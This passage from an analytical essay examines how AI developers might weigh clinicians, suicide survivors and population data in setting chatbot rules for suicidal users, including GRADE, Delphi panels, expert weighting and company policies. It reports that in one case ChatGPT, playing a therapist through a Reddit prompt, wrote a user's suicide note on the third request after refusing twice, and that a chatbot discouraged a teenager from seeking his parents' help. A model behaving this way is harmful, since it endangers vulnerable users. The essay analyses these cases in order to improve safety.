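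An opposing objection is that moving testimony can crowd out evidence about people who are absent. The US Senate hearing on chatbots in September 2025 is a fair test. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* lists three parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves, a children's safety advocate and a researcher. None testified as someone who had used a chatbot while suicidal. Raine, one of the parents, testified that he and his wife believed their son's death "was avoidable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025).

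The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, hours before the hearing, OpenAI promised new safeguards for teenagers, including controls that let parents set "blackout hours". The timing suggests that the hearing prompted the promise, although the Raines had also sued the company a month earlier. Blackout hours may well protect some teenagers, but they would also cut off a teenager who has nobody else to talk to at 2 a.m., and no witness at the hearing represented that view.

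The objection is sound, but it applies more to the choice of witnesses than to testimony itself. Stories of rescue can crowd out evidence just as easily. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) retells an essay by a woman who showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It answered her reasons for dying one by one, and she credits it with saving her life. Ignoring her or Raine would not supply the accounts that are missing. A developer can look for some of the missing people, such as those who tried a chatbot once and gave up, but cannot interview those who died.

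### What people know about their own crises

Testimony is strong evidence of how people receive a reply. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. One user, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", ended up going to sleep. That account alone shows that repeated referrals can make someone feel worse.

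People who have been suicidal can also describe the state of mind in which someone might read a reply. In an interview (Frances and Whiteside, 2025), Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, compares it to tunnel vision, in which the mind locks onto escape from pain. A developer might then doubt that someone in that state can work through a long list of suggestions, and could test a shorter reply.

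Testimony is also good evidence of why people hide suicidal thoughts, and here accounts from different settings agree.

- *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had concealed such thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, chiefly being hospitalised against their will, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.
- In *Non-disclosing youth*, 133 young people gave as a reason that their therapist might not keep the information confidential.
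- A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from her counsellor because she was studying away from her home state and didn't know the reporting laws.
- One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if she went into hospital.

People can misjudge their own motives, but these reasons are specific, and some clinicians have acted on them. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat military-affiliated clients say they now explain when they would recommend hospital and promise that it won't come as a surprise. A model could similarly tell users what usually happens when someone calls 988 and who, if anyone, may read the chat. These statements must be true, so a model should never promise confidentiality that the company does not offer.

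The third strength of testimony is that it reveals harms researchers had not planned to measure. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81.2% of participants had received generic replies. These correlated with bad outcomes almost as strongly as excessive agreement did (0.37 versus 0.39), though they sound like a minor annoyance. The correlation may partly reflect very distressed people finding more replies generic. One participant said that ChatGPT often forgets what it has been told and that this makes them feel worse. Clinicians who grade single replies in a test cannot see that a model forgot what the user said last week. Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice describes a similar gap, though prejudice need not be the cause here.

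Testimony also changes when researchers sort it into categories before it reaches the developer, and two careful readers may take different lessons from the same account. Varadarajan and colleagues based their survey on categories drawn from 230 Reddit posts. When three of the researchers independently coded 100 posts, their agreement (alpha) was 0.56 for the broad categories and 0.48 for the narrow ones.

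### Why testimony gives poor counts

Many people say they hide their distress, or take it to a chatbot, because they don't want to burden anyone. How many people say this depends on how researchers ask. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* looked for the reasons people give in TikTok videos.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share mentioning burden |
|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 202 chatbot users choosing reasons from a list | 62% |
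| Ajmani and colleagues | 53 chatbot users writing in their own words | 26% |
| *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* | 90 videos about hiding mental health problems | 4% |

The three sources used different samples and questions. The TikTok study also used a wider category, managing other people's feelings and impressions, which covered 31% of videos. All three show that the motive is real, but none shows how common it is among chatbot users.

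Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that chatbots may address a "disclosure gap", not only a lack of access to care. They found that 49.0% of participants gave an interpersonal reason as most important, compared with 18.8% who named cost or waiting times. But their list had four interpersonal reasons and only two about access, as they partly acknowledge. Two of the four were about having no trusted person to talk to, either at that moment or at all, which is a lack of access to people. The finding that burden was the most common reason is safer than the comparison between categories.

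Ajmani and colleagues report that none of their 53 respondents contacted a helpline afterwards. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that referrals by chatbots do not lead users to helplines, because only four respondents had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Even if each of those four had had a 50% chance of calling, there would be a 6% chance that none did. In the Koko trial, some users did report using a crisis service after a referral.

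Surveys of current users can overstate how often a chatbot helps, because people it didn't help are more likely to have stopped using it. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support. People who had tried it and stopped were not eligible. Suppose that 1,000 people try a chatbot and it helps half of them. If 80% of those it helped and 20% of the others keep using it, a later survey of users will reach 400 people it helped and 100 it didn't. The survey will show that the chatbot helped 80% of users, although it helped only 50% of the people who tried it. Clinicians can make a similar error, known as the clinician's illusion, because people with long-lasting illnesses are overrepresented among the patients they see.

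In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 58 people with depression or anxiety and asking whether they would turn to a chatbot, so people who dislike chatbots could answer too.

Attempt survivors have a similar limitation, because they cannot speak for people who died. Saltz and Leibowicz note that men die by suicide more often and women attempt it more often, and 66% of the respondents in the study by Ajmani and colleagues were women. Unlike many people who died, volunteers are also willing to talk about their suicidal thoughts. Freedenthal cites a review in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied having such thoughts in the week before, and says the share is two-thirds when larger studies are given more weight.

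Users who find a chatbot helpful may still be at risk. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of participants often found their chats helpful, and only 3.0% often found them harmful. Yet 54.0% said that a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of the 21 who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 reported at least one of these. Participants were recalling a year of chats, and people who were very unwell may have read more into a reply or drawn worse replies from the model. Even so, a developer who tracked only satisfaction would miss the problem.

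Finally, people can say what they did after a chat but not what they would have done without it. Sixty percent of respondents in the study by Ajmani and colleagues took a constructive step afterwards, such as using a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. Some would probably have done so anyway. The researchers also asked for each person's most memorable experience, which is unlikely to be typical.

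### What one chat log can establish

Sophie Rottenberg had worked as a public health policy analyst. Months after her death, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which her mother shared with NPR. Rottenberg had used it for recipes and cover letters. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry.

The log shows that persistence could defeat a safeguard in the version of ChatGPT Rottenberg used. When she told "Harry" about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included seeing a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. It refused to write her suicide note the first two times she asked, but wrote it the third time. OpenAI says it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses. Testers can try the same requests on current models, but the log doesn't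 show that those models would fail too.

It also shows that a model can recommend the right services to someone who nevertheless dies. It is unknown whether Rottenberg called 988. Reiley suspects that her daughter ignored the advice because it came as a mass of bullet points, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the log. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, noticed that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Readers can see that omission in the log, but they can't know what Rottenberg would have answered.

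The case is weaker support for alerting families than it first appears. Reiley told Hepburn that her daughter, Rottenberg, phoned her parents on 14 December 2024 and said she had considered taking her own life, although NPR's headline says that Rottenberg told no one about her agony except ChatGPT. Her parents drove to another state to fetch her, and she persuaded them that the moment had passed. She died about seven weeks later. An alert might have told them more, because she had told ChatGPT that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but she might also have persuaded them again not to worry.

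Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that "she might be alive today". Freedenthal finds it unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy. At 25, long before chatbots, she wrote her parents a suicide note saying that she had hidden her feelings from them on purpose. She also cites studies in which 39% of young Australians with suicidal thoughts had not told their therapist, and 48% of American adults who had considered suicide had hidden it from a therapist or doctor. People often hide suicidal thoughts, so Rottenberg could have kept silent without ChatGPT, but none of this shows whether ChatGPT led her to hide more. Answering that for people in general would require comparing how much similar people tell others when they do and don't have a chatbot to confide in, and no study can answer it for Rottenberg herself.

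Generalising from one death can also lead to the wrong rule. In The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, Adam Raine's father says ChatGPT discouraged his son from seeking his parents' help. Rottenberg's chatbot urged her to contact other people. A rule against discouraging disclosure would address the first failure but not the second. The second needs something more like Whiteside's suggestion that the model ask what makes it hard to tell anyone and help the user find the words.

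### When such people help write the guidance

Developers and researchers have begun to consult people with lived experience, but the results are hard to find. The closest example is the Partnership on AI workshop of March 2026, where people who had experienced suicide or self-harm joined AI companies, clinicians and researchers. In the workshop's primer, Saltz and Leibowicz relay warnings from people with this experience that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. They also raise the idea that a chatbot might act less like an emergency service and more like a trained member of the public, who asks direct questions and guides the person towards help. They mention Anthropic's partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention but report no results from it.

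These consultations have shaped documents, but no published study appears to have measured whether they changed outcomes for chatbot users. A developer could test this by having clinicians write one version of a crisis reply and having clinicians and suicide attempt survivors write another together. It could then randomly assign users to the two versions and compare how many in each group later contact another person.

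## Ways of combining the three sources

A developer has to turn clinicians' ratings, survivors' accounts and death counts into one instruction. The people who write medical guidelines face a similar task when nobody has tested a treatment well, and they have worked out methods that a developer can borrow.

### How certain is the evidence?

Many guideline writers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high. It starts other studies of treatments at low, because the people who received a treatment may already have differed from those who didn't.

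The rating can then move. The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* lists five reasons to lower it:

- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, when the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- imprecision, usually because there were too few cases
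- publication bias, when unwelcome results stay unpublished

An observational study can be rated higher if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely confounding would have made the effect look smaller.

The studies of crisis-line callers had no comparison group, and Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate such evidence very low. The Koko trial starts with a high rating because it assigned users at random. It would probably drop to low, losing one level for its missing follow-up answers and another for indirectness, since it did not measure safety.

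Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only the treatment can cause. A database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy gave a trustworthy rate of bowel perforation, 0.85 per 1,000, without a comparison group, because bowels rarely perforate by themselves in a given month. Annoyance with a helpline banner is similar, since a banner can't annoy someone who hasn't seen it. A developer can therefore estimate the annoyance in the helpline inequality by surveying a sample of users who saw the banner, but estimating the benefit requires a comparison group, because people also calm down without a banner.

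GRADE gives evidence a low starting rating on subjects where trials are impossible. The evidence that news coverage leads to imitative suicides therefore starts at low, and a 13% rise is too small an effect to raise the rating. A low rating means that the estimate could well change, not that the belief is probably false.

*Comparison of the Informed Health Choices Key Concepts Framework to other frameworks* cites a study in which trained people rated evidence more consistently when they used GRADE than when they relied on intuition. The study supports using GRADE to help raters agree, but it doesn't show that patients do better under the resulting guidelines.

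### From a rating to a decision

GRADE users move from evidence to a decision by working through a second list of questions, which Moberg, Oxman and colleagues (2018) describe in *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework*. For the helpline rule, the main ones would be:

- Benefit: do users who see the number end up safer or less distressed?
- Harm: how many feel dismissed and close the chat?
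- Values: how much do the people affected care about each outcome, and do they differ?
- Acceptability: would users, families and crisis services accept the rule?
- Feasibility: can the helplines answer the extra calls, and does the model know which country the user is in?

The full list also covers the seriousness of the problem, the certainty of the evidence, cost and fairness. The panel writes down its judgement on each question with the evidence behind it, and can record dissent.

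*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for cases where the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and, normally, the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. Other recommendations are conditional. A developer could treat a strong recommendation as a candidate for a hard rule and a conditional one as a default. The paper also allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in special circumstances. Refusing to describe suicide methods would probably qualify, because a mistake could be fatal and most users would lose little from a refusal.

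Moberg and colleagues illustrate the process with a World Health Organization recommendation on women's groups that discuss problems around pregnancy. The panel judged the benefits to be moderate but uncertain and the harms trivial, and had no research on how much women valued the outcomes. It still recommended the groups for rural areas with little access to health services, probably because researchers had studied them there.

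People had to agree on each of those judgements. *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2019) rejects the usual distinction between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines because both require consensus.

### What experts saw and what they conclude

In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman separate expert evidence (what an expert has observed) from expert opinion (what the expert concludes). A surgeon who says he operated on 100 men with prostate cancer and none died of it is giving evidence. If he says the operation works, he is giving an opinion, because some of those men might have survived without surgery.

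Lived experience can likewise be divided into opinion and evidence. "ChatGPT saved my life" is an opinion, though it may be correct, whereas "I told it I had a plan, and afterwards I phoned my sister" is evidence.

For a guideline on a rare clotting disorder, Schünemann and colleagues used a form to ask experts how many patients they had seen and how large an effect each treatment had. They pooled the answers, treated them like a series of case reports and rated their certainty very low. Even this form mixed observations with conclusions, because the size of an effect is partly a conclusion. A developer could separate the two more clearly by asking crisis counsellors how many suicidal people they gave a helpline number to last year, how many later said they had called, and how many never came back.

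Medical guidelines often fall short of this standard. *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines* (Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos, 2025) examined the methods manuals of 98 medical societies. Sixty-five mentioned expert opinion, and 47 of those used it to fill gaps in the evidence. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* looked at 2,390 recommendations in 69 guidelines. The guideline writers had labelled 907 of these expert opinion and gave no reason for 91% of those labels.

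Nagavci and colleagues define expert opinion more broadly than Schünemann and colleagues would, to include indirect evidence and reasoning from how a disease works. A later proposal, *The Semmelweis Framework*, builds on this broader definition and distinguishes the foundations an opinion can have. A developer can use either vocabulary, as long as somebody records the opinion's foundation next to the rule. Otherwise, "Our clinicians recommend this" could mean that they have watched hundreds of people react to a helpline number or that they all used the same textbook.

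### Delphi panels

A Delphi panel collects opinions without letting the most outspoken members dominate. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over two or three rounds.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews how well Delphi groups perform. They did better than pooled separate opinions in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

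Those results are encouraging for forecasts, which can eventually be checked, but panels also write guidance that is harder to check. Mental health first aid guidelines, including those on suicidal thoughts, came from Delphi studies because researchers considered trials of individual techniques impractical or unethical. However carefully researchers collect the answers, a panel can only report what its members believe. When no-suicide contracts were routine, a Delphi panel might well have endorsed them. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* warns that seeking consensus can reproduce a profession's usual ways of thinking and leave too little room for new findings.

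A separate panel gives people with lived experience some protection against being outvoted by researchers. *Involving young people with lived and living experience of suicide* describes a study with one panel of young people and one of researchers, 49 members in all. An item entered the guidelines only if more than 80% of each panel rated it essential or important. But this rule also excludes any item that only one panel supports strongly enough. If 95% of people who had been suicidal wanted a model to keep their secrets and only 60% of clinicians agreed, the guidelines would not mention secrecy.

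### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi panels normally count every member equally, whereas Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. Each expert answers the questions of interest, along with calibration questions from the same field with answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

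*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains that an expert's score is statistical accuracy (how well the ranges fit the true answers) multiplied by informativeness (roughly, how narrow the ranges are). Experts below a cut-off for accuracy usually get no weight. Someone who answers "between 0% and 100%" to everything would get hardly any weight either, because that range is too wide to be informative.

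Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Panels weighted this way scored higher than equally weighted panels in 42 studies. They did so because their ranges were narrower, although their statistical accuracy was modestly lower.

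In Colson and Cooke's results, weighting also reduced prediction errors by about 39% compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates. They report a 65% reduction, but 65% is how much larger the errors were with the simple average. Cooke invented the method, and he and Colson acknowledge that earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results.

A developer could find good calibration questions in its own logs. For example, it might ask clinicians to estimate in how many of 200 past conversations the user wrote again after receiving a helpline number. Clinicians who estimate this well deserve more weight on similar questions, but perhaps not on whether giving a helpline number prevents deaths, which takes a different skill to judge. No calibration question can identify the right trade-off between annoying users and helping them.

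### Adding a belief to a count

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine a belief with data. The developer treats the belief as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, then adds the real cases. If a belief *m* has the weight of *w* cases, and the data show *x* out of *n*, then

combined estimate = (*w* × *m* + *x*) ÷ (*w* + *n*)

As an illustration, suppose clinicians think that 12% of US suicides happen in December, while records list 3,900 December deaths out of 49,000. A developer gives the clinicians' belief the weight of 200 deaths, which means adding 200 imaginary suicides to the records, 24 of them in December. The combined estimate is 3,924 ÷ 49,200, or 7.98%, compared with 7.96% from the records alone, so the belief barely changes the result. It would need the weight of 50,000 deaths to raise the estimate to 10%.

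Suppose hardly anyone has studied a question, such as what share of suicidal users keep talking after a model gives them a helpline number. Clinicians estimate 70%, and the developer gives their estimate the weight of 50 cases. In a small trial, 24 of 60 users keep talking, which is 40%. The clinicians' estimate therefore counts nearly as much as the trial, and the combined estimate is 59 ÷ 110, or about 54%, with a 95% interval from roughly 44% to 63%.

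Before using the 54%, the developer should ask why the two sources differ so much. If both described the same people, a 30-point gap would arise by chance less than once in 500 times. Perhaps the clinicians were thinking of clients who already trusted them, while the trial counted strangers typing to a chatbot. In that case the trial result is the one the developer needs, and the 54% fits neither group. Cooke and colleagues give a more extreme example. One expert is nearly sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is nearly sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider almost impossible.

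The weight is also easy to inflate. If ten clinicians all learned the December belief from the same supervisor, adding up their weights would count one belief ten times.

### Discounting a source that may be biased

The simplest way to discount the clinicians' estimate is to give it less weight. If the developer suspects that the clinicians remember their successes best, it could count their 70% as 25 cases instead of 50, which lowers the combined estimate to 49%. Counting it as 10 cases gives 44%.

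This works badly when the biased source is large. Suppose 10,000 current users rate a chatbot and 80% say it helped. Even at a tenth of their weight, these ratings would count as 1,000 cases and swamp a trial of 60. But they may all share one error, because people whom the chatbot didn't help have stopped using it, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove that error. It is better to ask how far off the source could be. If *p* is the share it reports, *n* the number of cases and *b* the typical size of its bias, whose direction is unknown, then

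effective weight = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *b*²]

With a typical bias of 10 percentage points, the 10,000 ratings count as only 16 cases. The same formula can test the December result. If errors in the records typically shifted December's share by half a percentage point, the 49,000 deaths would count as about 2,800. The combined estimate would rise to 8.2%, still below the 8.5% expected if suicides were spread evenly across the year.

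If the developer knows the direction of the bias, it should correct the figure before discounting it. In the earlier invented example, satisfaction was 80% in a survey of current users, but the chatbot had helped only 50% of those who tried it.

Guyatt and colleagues use a blunter rule. When sound studies provide substantial evidence and their results differ importantly from those of studies at risk of bias, they use only the sound ones. When the results are similar, they use all the studies. They admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, so how much to discount a study is a judgement. A developer should make that judgement before seeing the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to discount whatever is inconvenient.

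### Data, judgement or open disagreement

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which source should prevail when they conflict. Some would follow data wherever data exist. JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition* describes David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, as "vehement" in rejecting expert opinion. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which Nagavci and colleagues quote, holds that expert opinion and clinical experience "cannot substitute for the body of evidence".

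This position settles the December question immediately but helps little with the helpline rule, because apparently no trial has tested the rule's causal claim. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites research by Pichowicz and colleagues in which chatbots failed to adequately direct people in crisis to help, but that finding doesn't show whether referrals work. A developer who follows the data could keep the helpline number for now and run a trial. The trial might measure what is easy to count, such as taps on a banner, and miss users who felt dismissed and left.

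Others would defer to the clinician who knows the case. Forsyth (2019), in *What is opinion and what is evidence?*, replies to Schünemann and colleagues that medicine is not an exact science and that the best clinicians are thought to have reliable judgement as well as knowledge. Trisha Greenhalgh, a British professor of primary care, made a fuller case with Jeremy Howick and Neal Maskrey in a 2014 essay, *Evidence based medicine: a movement in crisis?* They argued that commercial interests had misused the "evidence based" label, that there were too many guidelines for anyone to follow, and that many proven benefits were too small to matter to patients. They also complained that rigid rules and computer prompts can crowd out what the patient came to discuss. They wanted to reform evidence-based medicine so that skilled professionals apply evidence to one person at a time.

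Their complaint about prompts fits the helpline rule well, since reciting 988 whenever the word "suicide" appears is such a prompt. Their remedy is harder to apply because no clinician is in the conversation, and a psychiatrist who writes a rule in advance knows no more about the particular user than a statistician does. The developer can let the model decide when and how to mention the helpline, but then it relies on the model's judgement, which needs its own tests.

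Rule writers can also leave the disagreement visible. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation* reports a modified Delphi study that did not seek consensus. The researchers let panellists explain their views and looked for areas of conflict as well as agreement, partly because critics say the usual Delphi method forces consensus. Jafari and colleagues' proposal to keep the spread of psychiatrists' ratings has the same aim.

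For the helpline rule, such a record would state that some clinicians want the number in the first reply, that some survivors found this cold, and that no trial has been done. This would be honest and would help researchers decide what to study. The developer must still choose a reply, but it can leave part of the choice to the user by having the model ask whether they want a number now or would rather talk first. This suits someone who is thinking about suicide in general terms, but someone who has a method at hand should get the number without having to choose.

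### Giving each claim to the source best placed to judge it

Rule writers can split a rule into its claims and decide separately which source should settle each one. The three positions all have problems because each picks one way of settling a whole rule.

| Claim in the helpline rule | Best placed to judge it | What others can add |
|---|---|---|
| How many users who mention suicide are at risk | Counts from logs, with follow-up | Clinicians can help define "at risk" |
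| Whether the number makes users safer | A randomised comparison | Counsellors and callers can report what they observed |
| How the number comes across | Current users and people who have been suicidal | Clinicians have seen many reactions |
| How much annoyance is acceptable for each person helped | The people affected, with the developer answerable for the choice | Statisticians can estimate both amounts |

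Schünemann and colleagues support part of this division. They consider evidence from patients particularly important for judging how people value outcomes and whether a treatment is acceptable and feasible. *GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* quotes a related slogan, "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions". The developers of a therapy app and of a general chatbot could use the same summary of the effects of giving out helpline numbers and still write different rules, because their users differ.

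A serious objection is that facts and values do not separate cleanly. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* gives the example of a hypothetical treatment that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and safe, a panel might recommend it for any benefit above 0.5%. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so the evidence counts as precise. If the drug is toxic, the panel might require a benefit of 1%. The interval crosses that threshold, so a judgement about side effects leads the panel to lower what looks like a technical rating of the same evidence.

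People can still record the two parts separately. The interval runs from 0.6% to 2.0% whatever anyone thinks of side effects, and only the judgment that it is "precise enough" depends on the threshold. Under GRADEpro's guidance, panels should make that threshold explicit, while systematic reviewers, who only summarise the evidence, should not base precision ratings on such trade-offs.

Dividing claims into facts and values works once the numbers exist, but values also influence which numbers anyone collects. If a company records calls to helplines but never asks whether users felt able to confide in the model again, discussing values later can't supply the missing figure. People with lived experience therefore need a say in choosing what a trial measures, as well as in judging its results. With that change, the division is sound as long as there is a record of who decided what, even if the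 boundary between facts and values is imperfect.

### Rules written before the evidence exists

Sometimes the source best suited to answer a question can't yet provide evidence, as with the helpline rule's claim about safety. Waiting for evidence is also a decision, because the model will respond to suicidal users in the meantime. In such situations, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issues interim guidelines and warns that they may change when better evidence arrives. Moberg and colleagues list options between full adoption and rejection: adopting a measure while evaluating its effects, piloting it first, limiting it to some settings, or postponing the decision.

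How much evidence a developer needs for a rule should depend partly on how easily it can undo the rule and its effects. It can remove a banner or switch off alerts to relatives overnight. A user who found the banner annoying has lost little, but the developer can't take back an alert it has already sent. Weak evidence may therefore be enough for the banner, while alerts call for a small pilot with users who have agreed to it. Even a banner may be hard to remove, because people could blame the removal for the next death.

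A provisional rule also needs a review date, or it can last for years because nobody has a reason to reopen it. Developers replace their models often, and a new model may follow the same instruction in a colder or warmer tone. A sensible schedule would be a review every six months or at each major release, whichever comes first.

Finally, the developer should state in advance what finding would change the rule. Suppose the current rule is to give the number first, and some clinicians would prefer the model to ask what might make calling difficult and then give the number. The developer could commit to switching if the second version raised the share of users who tap through to the helpline from 5% to 6%, without more of them leaving the chat. By a standard approximation, the users needed in each group are

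*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two shares and *d* the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Here *n* is about 8,300. A company with ChatGPT's traffic could reach that number within a day. A therapy app with 100 suicidal users a week would need more than three years, so it would have to pool its data with other companies or look for a larger effect.

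A tap is not a call, and a call is not a life saved, so GRADE users would lower their certainty for indirectness. The developer's file on the rule might then read:

- Rule: give the local helpline number when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.
- Basis: callers feel better by the end of a call, and clinicians recommend it. No trial has tested the effect of showing the number.
- Certainty that it makes users safer: very low.
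- Dissent: some people who have been suicidal find the number dismissive when it comes first.
- Reversible: yes.
- Next review: in six months or at the next major release.
- Would change if: asking first raises taps from 5% to 6% and no more users leave the chat.

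## What developers do and what the law requires

No large developer appears to publish a file like that for any of its rules. Companies describe in general terms whom they consulted and how well their models scored. California and New York now require some developers to have a suicide protocol, and outside groups have begun to test how the models behave.

### OpenAI

OpenAI describes a five-step process. Staff map possible harms, then measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. They review the definitions and policies with outside experts, retrain the model and change the product, and then measure again. The experts include a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October 2025 update of ChatGPT by writing ideal replies, analysing or rating models' replies, or giving general advice.

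That account does not mention people with lived experience and cites no study for any particular instruction. It justifies a priority by how common a problem is only once, where OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because they are "relatively common mental health emergencies". OpenAI also says that clinicians validated its areas of focus, but clinicians see a skewed sample, so counts are a better guide to how common an emergency is among ChatGPT's users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about half its figure for suicidal planning or intent.

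OpenAI also measures how often its clinicians disagree, and says this helps it align the model with "sound clinical judgment". It does not say whose judgment counts as sound when the clinicians disagree.

In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries to ChatGPT, which it describes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. If a user described a suicide plan on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question about medication on Wednesday, the note could change the reply. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

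Clinicians advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context matters and how long the model should take it into account. The right length of time depends partly on how quickly suicidal intent fades, and clinicians get poor feedback on that. OpenAI does not say what period it chose or why.

OpenAI reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but it gives no starting rate, so the result is hard to interpret. A rise from 40% to 60% would fit, as would a rise from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here than in an ordinary reply because a mistaken summary could make the model more cautious with someone in several later chats. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether users can read or correct the summaries.

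OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, described earlier, lets users choose the contact. This is a reasonable compromise between bereaved parents who want someone to be told and suicidal users who want privacy. But it will do little for people who deliberately hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone, since they are unlikely to name anybody.

### Anthropic

Of the four companies considered here, only Anthropic mentions people with lived experience in describing its methods. It works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts or self-harm to advise on Claude's replies. Anthropic says their advice will inform training, product design and testing. It has not said which instructions changed as a result, or what happens if the clinicians and the people with personal experience disagree.

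ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the helplines in Claude's banner and advised Anthropic on empathetic crisis response. A verified directory helps developers apply the helpline rule correctly, for example by not giving a British user an American number. It does not establish whether showing the number makes anyone safer.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message, and to look for the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. This exercise is the closest Anthropic's method comes to epidemiology. The people asking "How many people survive an overdose?" might include nurses, students, worried parents, and people considering an overdose. The exercise resembles the earlier calculation of how likely it must be that a user needs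 an action before the action is worth taking.

Claude, however, has to guess the probability, and its guess might be as skewed as a clinician's if the writing it learned from dwells on dramatic cases. Anthropic could check this by asking Claude to estimate what share of senders are at risk for a few hundred types of message, then comparing its estimates with reviewed conversations. The exercise is a good way to make the model consider users who are not in danger, but it doesn't help when a psychiatrist and a survivor disagree about what users in danger need.

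Anthropic has published test results on both kinds of error, though for models it has since replaced. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic decided what counted as appropriate, so the figures measure how well Claude follows the company's standard, but not whether the standard is right.

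### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have said less. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as of February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when a filter classified a prompt as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Meta offered outside developers a classifier, Llama Guard, with a category for suicide and self-harm, and let them decide whether to block the replies it flagged.

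Ending the conversation is the kind of withdrawal that Judd and colleagues feared users would experience as rejection. Google told Axios, for *Study* (2026), that it applies a "research-backed approach" to its AI tools, but did not name any research in its statement. The table's entries for Google and Meta are based on the comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz.

| Developer | Clinicians | Lived experience | Population data | Study cited for a specific rule | How it settles conflicts |
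|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Not mentioned | Counts from its own traffic | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | An exercise without figures | None | Not stated |
| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
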